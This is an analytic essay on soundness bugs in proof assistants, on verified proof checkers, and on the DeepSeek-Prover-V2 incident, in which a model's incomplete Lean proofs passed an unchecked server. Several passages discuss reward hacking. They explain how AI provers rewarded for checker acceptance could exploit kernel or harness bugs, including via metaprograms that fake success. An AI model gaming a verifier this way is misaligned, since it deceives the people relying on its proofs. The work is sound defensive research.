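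Several security advisories from 2026 describe bugs in the same parts of Rocq, though these may not be among Stérin's seven. VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts non terminating fixpoint* describes a bug in how Rocq checks groups of recursive functions that call one another inside a larger recursive function. The termination checker treats a parameter as uniform if every recursive call passes it along unchanged, and it assumes that a uniform parameter stays as small as it was at the start. But it checked only the calls that a function makes to itself. If the functions called only each other, it treated every parameter as uniform, including one that grew. This made it possible to define a number equal to its own successor, which is a contradiction. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* dates the bug to Coq 8.20 and the fix to Rocq 9.2.0.

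Red Hat describes a related gap. A recursive function can pass itself as an argument to a second function, which then calls it on something that isn't smaller. The checker detected this call when the second function was an ordinary definition, because it unfolded the definition, but it didn't follow the call when the second function was itself recursive. This made it possible to define a type L that is equal to "L implies False". Suppose we have a proof of L. It is also a proof that L implies False, so applying it to itself gives False. This argument proves that L implies False without assuming anything. It is therefore a proof of L, and applying it to itself proves False with no assumptions.

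In a third bug, universe checking could stay off after the module that turned it off had ended. According to VulnCheck's *rocq prover through universe checking state desynchronised after module close*, Rocq keeps two copies of the setting and turned only the main one back on when the module ended. If the user asked, Rocq reported that checking was on, but the kernel still accepted proofs that it should have rejected.

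### A circular definition in Isabelle

Isabelle's best-documented soundness bug came from definitions. A definition should be harmless because it only names something that already exists, but this is no longer true if definitions can be circular. For example, if we could define a number n as n + 1, we could derive a contradiction. A proof assistant therefore has to detect circular definitions.

This is harder in Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle for higher-order logic, because of overloading. The same symbol can have different definitions for different types, so ≤ can mean one thing for numbers and another for lists. In *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, Kunčar and Popescu found that a circular chain of definitions could pass through the definition of a type, where Isabelle didn't check for it.

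Popescu later posted their example to the Isabelle mailing list. It goes as follows.

1. Declare a constant c that can have any type, and leave its definition for later.
2. Define a new type T whose elements are True and the true-or-false version of c. If c is True, these are the same, and T has one element. If c is False, T has two.
3. Now define c for truth values: c is False if T has exactly one element, and True otherwise.

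If c is True, then T has one element, so c is False. If c is False, then T has two elements, so c is True. Either way we have a contradiction, and Isabelle accepted all three steps.

Kunčar and Popescu fixed this by making the check follow dependencies through types as well as constants. Here c and T depend on each other, so Isabelle should reject the last definition. The web page for *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* offers a patch that adds the new check to the 2014 version of Isabelle, and Popescu confirmed that the example fails in the 2016 version. Kunčar and Popescu also proved that definitions which pass the new check can't make the logic inconsistent.

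*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) recounts earlier work on the problem. In 1997 Markus (now Makarius) Wenzel sketched conditions for safe overloading, but for an idealised version of Isabelle that didn't mix overloading with type definitions. In 2006 Steven Obua found that the real system accepted inconsistent definitions. He proposed checking definitions with an external program, while Wenzel and Florian Haftmann proposed a simpler and stricter check inside the kernel, which ruled out a few existing theories. These analyses still missed circular definitions that went through types.

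Later work has examined the repair. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) gives the first machine-checked proof that higher-order logic with overloading is consistent. It follows Kunčar and Popescu's pen-and-paper proof and corrects two mistakes in how that proof treats variable names and substitution. Rocq's missing lift was an error of the same kind. *A Verified Cyclicity Checker* adds an algorithm, proved correct, for finding circular definitions. The algorithm works only for a restricted form of overloading, because no algorithm can decide in general whether overloaded definitions terminate.

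Isabelle uses the LCF architecture, in which only the kernel can create theorems. This protects users from bugs outside the kernel, but the trusted code itself accepted the circular definition. Kubota quotes Wenzel as saying, in response to people who expected better, that anyone whose work assumes an LCF-style prover is 100 percent correct needs to rethink what they are doing.

### HOL Light and PVS

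HOL Light has one of the smallest kernels in use. On the Isabelle mailing list in 2012, Mark Adams put it at about 500 lines, depending on how one counts, and the kernels of most similar systems at a few thousand. Adams had written a proof checker called HOL Zero and paid $100 to anyone who found a new way to fool it. He added that most HOL systems, perhaps all, had at some point contained errors in delicate operations such as substitution.

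John Harrison, who created HOL Light, had by then proved its kernel consistent. According to Adams, the proof dealt with only one kind of weakness. HOL Light runs inside OCaml, a programming language whose protections can be bypassed. At the time, for instance, a program could alter a piece of text after the kernel had stored it. Adams could prove False in about five lines of code without leaving a trace in the system's records. Makarius made the general argument in 2015 that even a fully verified kernel is unreliable if users can interfere with it through an unsafe language.

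Replaying a recorded proof elsewhere largely avoids this weakness. HOL Light's kernel has an excellent reputation. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) describes HOL Light as a proof checker that "has survived particularly intense audits", and says this kind of confidence is why people are happy to let language models write proofs.

PVS, a proof assistant from the research institute SRI, has no small LCF-style kernel, and Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel think this made it especially vulnerable, at least in the 1990s. They quote a 1998 comparison by David Griffioen and Marieke Huisman, who listed four bugs that had led to proofs of "true = false" and expected more. Griffioen and Huisman still recommended PVS. They found it very strict, letting through fewer mistakes than many human colleagues, and knew of only one case where someone had accidentally hit one of the fixed soundness bugs. Paulson, Nipkow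 and Wenzel reply that users deserve a much higher standard.

### Comparing the records

Paulson thinks LCF-style systems have the better record, and their design gives good reason to expect this. Most of the bugs in Rocq's list are in features that HOL Light's kernel doesn't have, such as a termination checker, universes, a module system and a bytecode machine. When a user defines a recursive function in HOL Light, code outside the kernel has to justify it from simpler principles, and a mistake there produces an error message instead of a false theorem.

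In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 2026), Paulson responds to a false proof that two Lean checkers had accepted. He writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knows someone will find a monstrous one tomorrow. Lean (2026) lists a fix for a kernel soundness bug in its 28 July release, so recent bugs are not confined to Rocq.

People usually reply to such comparisons that bug counts also depend on how many people look, and Rocq's list supports this. Gilbert's name appears on 13 of the 55 fixed and unfixed bugs, alone or with others. If he had worked on another proof assistant, Rocq's count would probably be lower and its kernel no sounder. Stérin's experiment is a more dramatic example, since a search that used three days' worth of compute added seven bugs to the count.

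Counts also depend on what developers publish. In the 2012 discussion, Adams said he would very much like developers to publish all the soundness problems they found, which suggests that many didn't. Rocq's list includes problems that another project might fix without comment, and a project that keeps no list can appear to have no soundness bugs. A fair comparison would give equally skilled searchers the same time and equally good hints for each system. Until someone does that, a kernel's size and simplicity seem a better guide to its soundness than its number of known bugs, particularly if capable people have tried hard to break it.

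The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of architecture and logic. HOL Light has an LCF-style kernel and a simple logic, while Rocq records proofs and has a rich logic. The termination and universe bugs come from the rich logic and would be an equal risk in an LCF-style kernel for the same logic. I would therefore put more weight on what a kernel has to do than on whether it stores its proofs.

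### Did any of these bugs spoil a published result?

Before AI provers, there seems to be no known case of a published theorem that turned out to be false because of a soundness bug. Paulson told Schmalz in 2012 that he had never seen work spoilt in this way, but had seen many pieces spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. The closest to a counterexample is the one accident that Griffioen and Huisman knew of in PVS.

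Monniaux and Boulmé use CompCert to explain why such accidents are so rare. For a Rocq bug to do damage there, the compiler's developers would have to trigger it by mistake while proving that a faulty optimisation was correct. The proof would have to look normal to anyone reading it, and the optimisation would have to fail too rarely for tests to catch. CompCert also leaves termination checking on throughout and makes little direct use of the fast evaluators. Similarly, a mathematician who tries to prove a false statement will usually get stuck long before stumbling on a flaw in the kernel.

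All of this depends on the author wanting a correct proof. In his reply to Paulson, Adams pointed out that this might change if formal proof became a big business. Companies would outsource it to contractors, and commercial pressure would tempt some of them to exploit soundness bugs. He compared those who dismissed the danger to people in the 1970s and 1980s who saw no risk in their computers' security holes. An AI system rewarded for every proof that the checker accepts has much the same incentive as Adams's contractors, and Stérin's experiment suggests that it may also be able to exploit such bugs.

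## Checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness

Tests are a poor way to find soundness bugs. As Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean*, these bugs tend to lie in cases that the developer never considered, so nobody writes a test for them. A proof that the checker is correct must cover every case. An attempt to prove Rocq's old termination checker correct would have failed at the missing lift, and a proof about Rocq's virtual machine would have failed at the 257th constructor. Researchers have proved checkers correct for several systems, and we call these verified checkers.

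### What the proof has to show

The author of the proof first describes the checker's logic inside a proof assistant. This model of the logic defines what a formula is, lists the inference rules, and defines a derivation as a series of steps that each follow one of the rules. The author also defines the checker there, as a function that takes a file and a statement and returns "accept" or "reject". The correctness theorem is then:

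*For every file f and statement p, if check(f, p) = accept, then p has a derivation in the model.*

The theorem doesn't limit what the checker rejects. A program that rejects everything satisfies it, and so does one that runs forever on some files. A recipient who worries about false proofs needs a guarantee about what the checker accepts, which the theorem provides. Some projects also prove the converse, completeness, which means that the checker accepts every valid proof.

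A derivation only shows that the rules lead to a formula. If the rules allow a contradiction, a checker can follow them perfectly and still accept a proof of False. Ruling this out requires a proof that the logic is sound, meaning that every derivable formula is true. The usual method is to give each formula a meaning in set theory and then show that each rule derives only true formulas from true formulas. False isn't true, so it has no derivation, and a checker that follows the rules never accepts a proof of it.

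### The limit set by Gödel's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem restricts where anyone can prove a logic sound. It applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. We can encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so statements about proofs in T become statements of arithmetic. One of these is Con(T), "no number encodes a proof of False in T". The theorem is that if T is consistent, T doesn't prove Con(T). In outline, the argument goes like this:

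1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is equivalent, by a proof in T, to "T does not prove G".
2. Suppose T proves G. Checking a proof is a finite computation, and T proves the result of any finite computation, so T proves "T proves G". But T also proves "T does not prove G", because that is equivalent to G. So T is inconsistent.
3. It follows that if T is consistent, T doesn't prove G.
4. The reasoning so far is elementary enough to carry out in T itself. T therefore proves "if Con(T), then T does not prove G", which amounts to "if Con(T), then G".
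5. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Suppose a proof assistant's kernel accepts every derivation in its logic. Using the same proof assistant to prove that the kernel never accepts a proof of False would prove the logic's consistency within the logic, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the logic would be inconsistent. Even if such a proof were possible, it wouldn't be much comfort, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

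Because of Gödel's theorem, some projects prove soundness in a stronger theory, usually by adding an axiom that provides more sets. Others prove only that the checker's code follows the rules. The theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it doesn't imply that the rules are consistent.

Neither response helps someone who doubts the logic. A stronger theory is, if anything, more likely to contain a contradiction than a weaker one. But most of the bugs in Rocq's list are implementation errors, which both kinds of proof can deal with.

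### HOL Light and Candle

In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison proved two consistency results about HOL Light. He defined its types, terms and inference rules inside HOL Light and gave them a meaning in set theory. One axiom of HOL Light's logic provides an infinite set. Without that axiom, finite sets are enough to interpret the rules, and ordinary HOL Light can construct a universe of finite sets, so Harrison could use it to prove the logic without the axiom consistent. The whole logic needed a larger universe, so he added an axiom that provides one and used the extended system to prove ordinary HOL Light consistent. Both proofs use a stronger theory than the one they prove consistent, as Gödel's theorem requires.

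Harrison's model left out the rules for making definitions, and he translated the kernel's few hundred lines of OCaml into logic by hand. People still ran the original OCaml program, so they lost no speed. But because the model didn't include OCaml itself, Mark Adams could still exploit the language that program ran in to prove False in about five lines.

Candle, a clone of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, closes this gap. Ramana Kumar and others had already added the missing rules for definitions in earlier work. Candle runs on CakeML, a programming language similar to OCaml. CakeML's compiler comes with a proof, in the proof assistant HOL4, that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. Candle uses this compiler on each command the user enters, then runs the result.

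The main theorem about Candle is that every theorem its machine code exports when run is valid in higher-order logic, whatever code the user enters. In an LCF-style system, the user's code runs alongside the kernel and could try to forge a theorem, so the result depends on a proof that no CakeML program can create a value of the protected type except through the kernel's functions. An AI prover could therefore write any tactic in Candle without being able to forge a theorem, whereas in ordinary HOL Light we have to trust that it doesn't use OCaml's back doors.

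The theorem assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists, because HOL4's logic is about as strong as HOL Light's and can't prove HOL Light's logic sound without an extra assumption. It also assumes that the processor behaves like the model used in the proof, and that the code connecting Candle to the operating system works. The program may run out of memory and stop, but that doesn't make it output anything false.

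The compiler took the most work, and a team of researchers had already spent years on it before Candle existed. Users also have a little work to do, because they have to edit HOL Light scripts that rely on OCaml features CakeML lacks.

### Milawa

Jared Davis built Milawa, a forerunner of Candle, for his 2009 doctoral thesis. Milawa's logic is much weaker than HOL Light's and deals with recursive functions on the data structures of the programming language Lisp. Its core accepts only proofs in primitive steps, and such proofs are enormous for interesting theorems. Davis solved this by letting users replace the checker with one that accepts larger steps, such as a whole chain of rewriting. Before the switch, the user must prove, with the current checker, that any formula the new checker accepts also has a proof in primitive steps. Davis repeated this about ten times and ended with a capable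 automated prover.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof shows only that the primitive rules can derive anything the new checker accepts. Proving that those rules are sound requires a separate system. Davis and Magnus Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its core, about 1,700 lines of Lisp, follows the rules. They combined this with a proof that Jitawa, a Lisp runtime that Myreen built for Milawa, runs Lisp programs correctly in x86 machine code. Since HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, they didn't need an extra axiom about sets.

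Jitawa does little optimisation, so Milawa's whole series of replacements took roughly eight times as long on it as on a conventional Lisp system. Milawa also has no large library of mathematics, so it matters more as a demonstration than as a tool for checking theorems.

### MetaRocq and Isabelle's verified checker

In the MetaRocq project (formerly MetaCoq), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues defined Rocq's typing rules in Rocq and wrote a type checker there as an ordinary function. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) they proved that every term the checker accepts is well typed under those rules. Proving Rocq's logic consistent is not a goal of the project.

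They assumed that Rocq's logic is normalising, meaning that any computation on a well-typed term terminates. The checker has to compute to compare types, so the guarantee that it terminates depends on this assumption. The assumption is strong because it implies consistency. A proof of False would have to compute to one of False's constructors, and False has none. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem therefore rules out a proof of normalisation in Rocq itself, unless Rocq is inconsistent.

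To run the checker, Sozeau and colleagues translate it into OCaml. The translation deletes the types and proofs that a running program doesn't need, and they proved this deletion correct. In the original version, they then compiled the OCaml code with an ordinary, unverified compiler. A later version, published in 2025, also proves completeness. While working on completeness, the team found that Rocq's official checker rejected some valid terms, and the developers fixed this in version 8.14.

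Rocq's list of critical bugs gives an idea of how much the theorem covers. MetaRocq's checker assumes the guard condition on recursive functions, so the proof doesn't cover a mistake like the missing lift. The 2020 version also left out modules. MetaRocq has no fast evaluators, so it avoids most of the bugs in that part of Rocq. The theorem does cover universes, a part of the kernel with a bad record.

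However, the checker can't yet replace the official kernel. According to Carneiro, it can't check Rocq's standard library because it lacks eta-conversion and template polymorphism. Eta-conversion is the rule that a function f equals the function that sends x to f(x). Template polymorphism lets a single inductive type serve several universes.

*Isabelle's Metalogic* (Nipkow and Roßkopf, 2021) describes a proof checker for Isabelle, a framework that represents several logics in one small common logic. Isabelle can optionally record its proofs, and the checker reads these records. Nipkow and Roßkopf proved in Isabelle/HOL that the checker accepts a proof only if the common logic's rules derive the theorem. Isabelle's code generator, which this work does not prove correct, turns the checker into a Standard ML program. They ran the program on the proofs of a range of theories but described it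 as inefficient.

This checker receives definitions as axioms. It would therefore have passed Kunčar and Popescu's circular definition, because the contradiction follows from axioms Isabelle had accepted. The checker protects against a kernel that misapplies a rule, but someone else still has to check that the definitions don't introduce a contradiction.

### Lean4Lean: a full checker with half a proof

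Sozeau's team proved their checker correct before it could handle all of Rocq. Mario Carneiro instead wrote a full checker for Lean first, then started proving it correct. His checker, Lean4Lean, is itself written in Lean.

Carneiro began Lean4Lean after Lean's soundness record had worsened. Nobody reported a soundness bug in any release of Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers kept a C++ kernel but made it faster by adding arithmetic on large numbers, direct access to structure fields, and nested inductive types. (A nested type contains itself inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees.) These features introduced a few soundness bugs. The rewrite also broke the external checkers that people had used with Lean 3.

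Lean4Lean reads a project's compiled files and checks each declaration after the ones it depends on. It is 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel, which is written in C++. In Carneiro's measurements, Lean4Lean took 58.8 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and the libraries it depends on, while the official kernel took 44.5. He attributes most of the difference to Lean's compiler and the way Lean represents data. Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean checkers, lists newer figures of 40.3 minutes for Lean4Lean and 33.7 for the official kernel in *Test "mathlib"*. The gap can be much wider on artificial tests, one of which takes the official kernel 0.15 seconds and Lean4Lean 11.5.

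Lean4Lean also leaves out a feature of the official kernel that lets a proof have the kernel compile a piece of code, run it and accept the result. Carneiro calls this feature "unsound by design" because the code can call C functions that have nothing to do with their definitions in Lean. Mathlib avoids the feature anyway. Lean4Lean also checks that addition and the other built-in number operations have the right definitions before it uses fast arithmetic for them. The official kernel assumes that they do, which is safe as long as nobody replaces Lean's basic library.

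### How the Lean4Lean proof works

The kernel's data type for expressions has twelve constructors, some of which exist only for speed or to carry notes for the elaborator. Carneiro defined a simpler type with six: variables, universes, named constants, function application, functions and "for all". A formal relation connects each kernel expression to its translation in the simpler type. For example, the kernel stores the number 1,000 in binary, but its translation is zero with the successor function applied a thousand times. Carneiro states the typing rules only for the simpler type, so they are short enough for a person to read.

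The functions that make up the kernel call one another in loops, which is awkward for proofs. Four of them are enough to cut every loop, and each has a specification:

- The function that compares two expressions may return "equal" only if the rules make them equal. The answer "not equal" carries no guarantee.
- Two functions compute an expression one stage further. Whatever they return must equal what they received.
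- The function that infers types may return a type only if the expression really has it.

Carneiro proves these specifications by induction on how deeply the calls nest. That requires a limit on the depth, so Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. He couldn't prove that the checker always finishes. A termination proof for a logic like Lean's usually needs about as much strength as a consistency proof, so Gödel's theorem would be an obstacle. The claim is also false, because Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed a well-typed term whose computation never ends in Lean.

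In Rocq, a function that never returns can prove False. The Coquand–Abel term also never finishes evaluating, but as far as anyone knows, it doesn't prove False in Lean. Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis proves Lean's logic consistent by interpreting it in set theory, and the argument doesn't depend on termination. The proof assumes the usual axioms of set theory and, for every natural number n, that there are n inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities too large for the usual axioms to prove that they exist. The thesis describes Lean 3, and its proof doesn't carry over directly to the nested types and structure rules of Lean 4.

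| Part of Lean4Lean | Implemented? | Proved correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing expressions, computing, inferring types | Yes | Yes, but relying on unproved conjectures |
| Access to the fields of structures | Yes | No |
| Inductive types, including nested ones | Yes | No, and the model of them is unfinished |
| Adding declarations to the environment | Yes | No |
| Running compiled code during a check | No | Not applicable |

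The main conjecture, unique typing, is that if an expression has two types, the rules make those types equal. Carneiro thought he had proved it in his thesis but later found an error in one of the lemmas. He still believes the conjecture is true. The consistency proof does not require it, but the proof about the type checker requires some form of it.

He considers the gap about adding declarations the most significant in the table. A kernel's job is to take in declarations one after another, but the theorem so far covers only checking an expression against a fixed store of results. The project has still progressed since an early draft of *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which reported only first steps towards relating the code to the theory.

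### A bug that came to light because a proof failed

Work on the unfinished proof has already uncovered a soundness bug in the official kernel. Every Lean expression carries a 64-bit summary, so the kernel doesn't have to keep searching the expression. Twenty of these bits record how far the expression refers to variables defined outside it. If all twenty are zero, there are no such variables, and the kernel can take shortcuts.

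Carneiro found an exploitable bug without running any tests, while trying to prove that one of these shortcuts was valid. He couldn't prove it because the number might not fit into 20 bits. Lean checked for this, but when the check failed, it printed an error message and continued with a default value of zero, which turned on all the shortcuts. The kernel could then miss a variable in a very deeply nested expression and treat two different universes as equal. After Carneiro reported the bug, the developers made the program crash instead of continuing.

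The repair left a problem for the correctness proof. Carneiro's proof needs the number to be the true one, however large, but Lean still has a definition under which it always fits into 20 bits. For now he assumes that the number is the true one, and he acknowledges that this assumption is unsound because it conflicts with the definition. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that a broken checker is correct. Nothing suggests that his proof uses the contradiction in this way, but readers must trust his honesty and care on this point, much as they would with a proof on paper.

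### Why a port inherits bugs

Carneiro deliberately wrote his kernel to be, in his words, "a close mirror of the C++ code". Both programs do the same things in the same order, so most of the oddities he finds while verifying Lean4Lean also occur in the official kernel. He hopes that a finished proof will be strong evidence that the C++ code is correct too.

The disadvantage became clear in July 2026, when the official kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture because it did not check part of a nested inductive type. Lean4Lean had the same bug because its handling of inductive types is a port of the official code, according to the Lean developers, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A programmer who ports code translates the existing checks, and nothing in the original shows that a check is missing. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey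 wrote separately in Rust, did check the part that the official kernel skipped, although the version then in use had another bug.

The correctness proof gave no protection either, because it doesn't yet cover inductive types. Carneiro describes Lean as having no termination checker like Rocq's, because the kernel generates the rules for recursion from each inductive type. This removes one well-known source of bugs but moves the complexity, and the risk of bugs, into the code that generates the rules. Lean4Lean adopted this code without proving it correct.

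A finished proof would probably have exposed the bug, which the developers classed as a mistake in the implementation and not in Lean's theory. Carneiro would have had to prove that everything in an accepted type declaration is well typed, and he would have had nothing to prove this from for the unchecked part, just as with the 20-bit field. But if he had written the model of inductive types by reading the C++ code, he could have copied the omission into the model, and the proof would have gone through.

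A separately written checker can share a bug with the official kernel even when a port of the kernel doesn't. In August 2026 the developers fixed another soundness bug, in how the kernel decides whether something is a proposition. Lean (2026) reports that nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, while Lean4Lean is believed not to have the bug. Still, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Lean4Lean as "not really an independent implementation". Someone who has already run the official kernel on an AI's proof learns more from running nanoda next than from running Lean4Lean, particularly if the proof declares unusual inductive types.

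Lean4Lean's current version rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena's collection, including one with an unused parameter in a nested type. It accepts 143 of the 150 valid ones. The seven it wrongly rejects include several small speed tests and a large file named navier-stokes-euler, which takes the official kernel eleven minutes. The limit on nested calls may be the reason. One of the speed tests has a valid and an invalid version, and Lean4Lean rejects both after 0.78 seconds, which suggests that it stopped at the same point in each. If so, its rejection of the invalid version doesn't show that it can detect the error. Wrong rejections inconvenience users, but they can't lead anyone to believe a false theorem.

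### What stays trusted after verification

A correctness proof replaces trust in the checker's code with trust in other things, only some of which are easier to inspect than the code.

Someone has to read the model of the logic and agree that it describes the logic they meant. This is usually better than having to read the checker's code, because a page of typing rules is easier to judge than thousands of lines of optimised C++. But the model may leave out the features that cause trouble, as with definitions in Harrison's proof and termination in MetaRocq's. If the rules in the model are wrong, the theorem still holds, but the checker is correct for a different logic from the one intended.

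Most of these theorems don't cover the parser, because they start with the proof already in memory as a data structure. Lean4Lean, for example, loads Lean's compiled files before the verified functions run. Flaws at the loading stage can be serious, as with coqchk, which could run arbitrary code when it loaded a malicious file.

**The compiler and the runtime.** Candle and Milawa come with proofs about their machine code. Isabelle's checker and Lean4Lean depend on ordinary compilers, and in the summer of 2026 several problems showed the risks of this for Lean. One was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object so that it knows when to free the memory. According to the Lean project, this 32-bit count could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and the runtime would then free memory still in use. An attacker could extend this into a proof of False.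 The fix prevents the corruption when the count overflows.

The official Linux releases also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. Bugs in that version could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases, and Lean now requires a newer one. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the overflow didn't affect it. Lean4Lean is a compiled Lean program and does use the runtime, and it would have done so even with a complete correctness proof.

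In Lean's library, too, the code that runs can differ from a function's definition. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a fault in a low-level function that extracts substrings. The firm's researchers found the fault with the help of GPT-5.6 and used it to make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault, and the developers have corrected the function. Anyone who proves a Lean program correct reasons about the definitions of such functions, and has to trust that the fast versions that run match those definitions.

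Even the proofs for Candle and Milawa rely on a mathematical model of the processor. A real chip may have design errors that aren't in the model, or a bit in its memory may flip. Running the check again on a different kind of machine is an easy precaution.

**The proof assistant used for the correctness proof.** The correctness proofs for Candle and Milawa rely on HOL4, while MetaRocq relies on Rocq, Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker on Isabelle, and Lean4Lean on Lean. A soundness bug in any of these proof assistants could let through a faulty correctness proof. This is unlikely when people write the proofs, for the same reason that soundness bugs have hardly ever invalidated a published theorem. Using a proof assistant to verify a proof checker is also less circular than it looks, because a second checker can check the correctness proof like any other proof.

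The danger is greater if an AI system writes the correctness proof. These proofs are long and tedious, so it is natural to delegate them. But a prover rewarded for getting past the old checker might complete the proof by exploiting a bug in it, and people would then have a certificate for a new checker that nobody had verified. The old checker's bugs would matter most in this proof, so the proof deserves at least as much independent checking as any theorem the new checker will later accept.

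## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and other trained provers that passed without a proof

An AI prover can get credit for a proof that the kernel never examined. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025 to write Lean proofs, got such credit at least three times in its published results. DeepSeek's server counted a proof as correct if Lean reported no problem with it, and an old version of Lean could drop a theorem without reporting one, so the kernel wasn't at fault.

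### Acceptance as the reward

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes two kinds of training that depend on whether Lean accepts the model's proofs. In expert iteration, the current model attempts problems that earlier versions couldn't solve, and the proofs Lean accepts are added to the examples the next version learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 32 candidate proofs of each theorem, and each candidate earns a reward of 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 otherwise. The GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) algorithm then makes the model more likely to write candidates like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to write candidates like those that scored below it.

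In the usual form of GRPO, a candidate's weight is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 24 of the 32 candidates pass, each of them has a weight of about 0.6. If only one passes, its weight is about 5.6. A candidate that passes through a loophole in the check therefore gets the most weight on the hardest theorems, where the model rarely finds a real proof. The loophole doesn't have to come up often, because each training iteration produces 8,192 candidates across 256 theorems. A pattern that turns up by accident in one candidate per thousand would appear about eight times per iteration.

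The program that rewarded DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs during training included more than Lean's kernel. Huajian Xin, one of the model's developers, explained that the checker for the previous version, V1.5, relied on Lean's warning messages, and that V2 presumably used the same method. The checker was therefore the whole server, which included the part of Lean that reads the file, the messages Lean printed, the script that interpreted them and, if a proof got that far, the kernel. Leni Aniva, who works on another interface to Lean, remarked that Lean has no single message for "this proof is not correct". A script that looks for failed proofs therefore has to recognise every message that can indicate failure.

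The server also has to run the model's code, because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which Lean executes while it processes the file. David Xu, a Lean user, pointed out that a model could in principle use them to issue operating-system commands and make the test program report success. Another user, Thomas Zhu, thought this very unlikely because the training data wouldn't contain examples. Alex Meiburg replied that a large language model's training data certainly includes Lean code that interacts with the operating system, and that the model could learn to use such code regularly after using it once for something harmless, such as a calculation. None of them reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had done this.

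### Two proofs in an appendix

DeepSeek announced that its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, had solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. Jiang (2025) shared the result on 30 April in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread in the Lean community's chat. The next day, Wang Jingting questioned two PutnamBench proofs by the smaller 7-billion-parameter model (7B) in the appendix of DeepSeek's paper. Both used a tactic called `apply?` and otherwise didn't seem to prove anything of substance. Jason Rute, a researcher in the field, agreed that one of them looked wrong, since it ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

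`apply?` is a search tactic. Someone stuck on a step uses it to list library results that might help, then replaces it with one of the suggestions. If no suggestion finishes the step, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder so they can keep working on the rest of the file.

Other users confirmed the problem within hours. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through the Kimina Lean Server, a similar checking program, which classed it as valid only with a placeholder. Pietro Monticone tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found them incomplete. Auguste Poiroux then checked all the proofs DeepSeek had released for miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems, and reported no issues. Monticone pointed out that one of those proofs contained `apply?`. Poiroux's tool had missed it because the tool relied on Lean's placeholder warning, which Lean 4.9.0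 didn't print for this proof.

The miniF2F problem is to prove that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 add up to at least n. The model reduced this to the hard part, a version of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and left that to `apply?`.

Three false proofs are known, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. The story soon spread beyond the Lean community. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, as saying that the PutnamBench proofs might be nonsense with a hidden placeholder.

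### Why Lean 4.9.0 printed no warning

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the silence to two faults that occurred together.

The first involves the placeholder, which comes in two kinds. The ordinary kind triggers a warning that the theorem uses `sorry`. Lean inserts the synthetic kind after an error so that it can continue, and hides later messages that might only be consequences of that error, because the error should already have been reported to the user. In the affected versions, `apply?` left a synthetic placeholder without reporting an error, so Lean hid the later messages even though the user had not been told of any problem.

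The second is a mismatch between universes, the levels that Lean, like Rocq, uses to avoid having a type of all types. Lean doesn't allow a proof to introduce a universe level that the theorem's statement doesn't mention. Both PutnamBench proofs introduced one by using `Cardinal.toNat`, a library function that converts the size of a possibly infinite set to a natural number. Lean detected the mismatch and abandoned the theorem, but the synthetic placeholder suppressed the error message. Zhu confirmed this for the first proof. The second wouldn't run because its indentation is faulty as printed, but it seems to depend on the same bug.

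Lean therefore reached the end of the file without reporting an error, but it had not added the theorem to its environment or sent it to the kernel. The standard command for building a Lean project also reported success.

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) explains that even a tool that rechecks compiled theorems with the kernel would not have caught the problem by itself, because there was no theorem to recheck. Asking Lean for the theorem's axioms would have caught it, if only because Lean would have reported the theorem as unknown. The server had never checked that the theorem existed.

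Rute at first called this a soundness bug in Lean, but withdrew the term after Patrick Massot objected that it refers to the kernel, which had accepted nothing. Massot was right about Lean, but DeepSeek's server did have a soundness bug, and it was the proof checker that mattered in training.

A tactic may leave a synthetic placeholder only if it also reports an error. Otherwise it must leave an ordinary placeholder. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but accounts differ on when. Users in Jiang's thread could reproduce the silent failure only in versions up to 4.12.0, while *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes all versions before 4.20.0 as affected. Perhaps the symptom disappeared before the developers fixed the cause. Either way, DeepSeek was using a version almost a year old.

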